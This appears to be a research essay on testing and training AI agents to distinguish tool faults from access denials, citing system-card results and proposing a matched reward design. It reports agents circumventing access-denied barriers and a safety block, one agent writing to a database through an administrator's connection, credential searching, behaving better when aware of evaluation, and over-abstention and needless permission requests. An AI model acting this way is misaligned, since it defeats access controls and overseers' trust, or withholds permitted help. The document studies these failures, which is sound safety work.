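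OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate tests for faults and denials. In one test, the model needs a search tool that isn't available, and the test measures whether the model says so in its final message. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed to say so ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

In another test, the model has just hit a barrier, such as an access-denied error, and should not look for a way around it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for one in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. OpenAI wrote this test after it had finished training Astra, so Astra can't have been trained on it. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and the models ran without the additional safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

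In a third test, another model had blocked one of the agent's commands as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol retried a similar command or bypassed the block in 5% of runs, while Astra never did.

Astra still made this mistake in more realistic work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with simulated tools, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one of the Astra runs, a user asked it to add fake users to a test workspace. Astra was denied access through the normal route, so it used an administrator's connection to write them directly into the database. Searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, was one of the few problems flagged more often for Astra than for Sol.

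Astra may sometimes behave well because it recognises a test. In the replayed tasks, its written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

These tests cover both relevant errors, but they don't require the model to distinguish a fault from a denial. In the broken-search test, the right response is always to admit the failure, and in the access-denied test it is always to respect the barrier. A model that gave up and said so at every obstacle would pass both. Anthropic's test of prompts that call for a missing tool has the same limitation. A test of whether a model can separate the causes needs cases where the tool's first reply looks the same but the right response differs.

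### A matched training design

In the complaints query, for example, the user always asks whether the customer has any open complaints, and the first reply is always `{"status": 200, "data": []}`. The designer sets a different hidden cause in each run and gives the agent two optional checks. One is a control search for another customer's complaint that is known to have been open since last month. The other reports whether the agent's account may read complaints at all, without revealing anything about this customer.

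| Hidden cause | Control search | Access check | Right report | Right next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer has no open complaints | Finds the known complaint | The account may read all complaints | No open complaints on record | None |
| The search misreads "open" | Misses it | The account may read all complaints | The search is unreliable | Search without the status filter, and report the fault |
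| The account may not read complaints, and the tool hides this | Misses it | The account may not read complaints | The account lacks access | Offer to ask an administrator |
| Any of these, with both checks out of service | No reply | No reply | Cause unknown | Say what is unknown, and suggest trying later |

The control search fails the same way for the fault and the prohibition, so the agent also needs the access check to tell them apart. The last row teaches the agent that it can't establish some causes with its tools.

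Suppose the three causes are equally common, the checks are out of service in a quarter of the runs, and a wrong report loses 3 points. An agent that always blames a policy will average about −1.67 points, one that always says "cause unknown" will average 0, and one that uses the checks and reports what they show will average 0.75. Deducting a small amount for each check would discourage the agent from running them when it already has the answer.

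The program should score the report and the next step separately, because an agent can get one right and the other wrong. It might report accurately that its account lacks access and then read the complaints from a backup. Or it might stop as it should but blame a technical problem. Reinforcement learning requires a single score, so the designer could give any run that breaks a rule the lowest possible score and add the two scores for all other runs. Otherwise, an agent could make up for a breach by reporting it honestly.

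Researchers have tried several parts of this design, but mostly in tests rather than training. Chandradevan and colleagues used paired searches, and SudoBench used paired scenarios, that kept the task the same and changed one fact. Kraishan scored noticing, changing course and recovering separately. None of these studies trained an agent on cases where the first reply is the same, the hidden cause is sometimes a fault and sometimes a prohibition, and the agent can use permitted checks to find out which. The training by Zhang and colleagues and by OpenAI didn't include such cases either.

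### Shortcuts

An agent can score well in training by relying on a clue that happens to accompany the right answer, most obviously an error message. Kraishan concludes from his results that agents respond to the error channel rather than to the content of a reply. If every fault in training came with an error message, the training would probably strengthen this habit, and the agent would still trust bad data marked as a success.

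The opposite shortcut is to treat certain words as proof of a prohibition. A training set should therefore include a 403 that enforces a real rule and an identical 403 from a misconfigured gateway, and give the agent a permitted way to find out which it has received. It should also include expired logins that produce error messages containing the word "unauthorised".

Other clues are harder to notice. If the simulated fault always takes two seconds longer than a genuine empty result, the agent may learn to identify the fault by the delay. Chandradevan and colleagues avoided a similar clue when they removed the passages containing the answer, by having their search tool still return the same number of passages.

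The mix of causes in the training data can also mislead the agent. Four in five of PALADIN's training examples contain a failure, which gives the agent plenty of practice at recovery but might also teach it to treat an ordinary empty list as a possible fault. Testing the agent with new tools, new wording and a different mix of causes would show whether it had learned to investigate or only memorised the training set.

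### Excessive abstention

As with the status line, tests in which every tool is broken can't show whether an agent abstains too readily, so developers should also report how often it declines when the tools work. An agent that admits 95% of failures but rejects a third of good replies would be of little use for routine queries.

Zhang and colleagues warn that their training may disadvantage some users more than others. It encourages the model to abstain where it usually fails, and language models tend to know less about minority cultures and less widely spoken languages. People who ask about those subjects could be told "not enough information" more often, even when a longer search would have found the answer. An overall accuracy figure might not show this, so developers should also compare abstention rates between subjects and languages.

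Agents can also ask for permission too often. When OpenAI repeated the GPT-5 deception tests on GPT-5.4 Thinking, it added a test for unnecessary confirmation requests, which it had seen in GPT-5.1 Thinking. In the matched design, the runs with no open complaints can measure this. Once the checks show that the search works and the account has full access, the agent should give the answer without asking an administrator for permission it already has.
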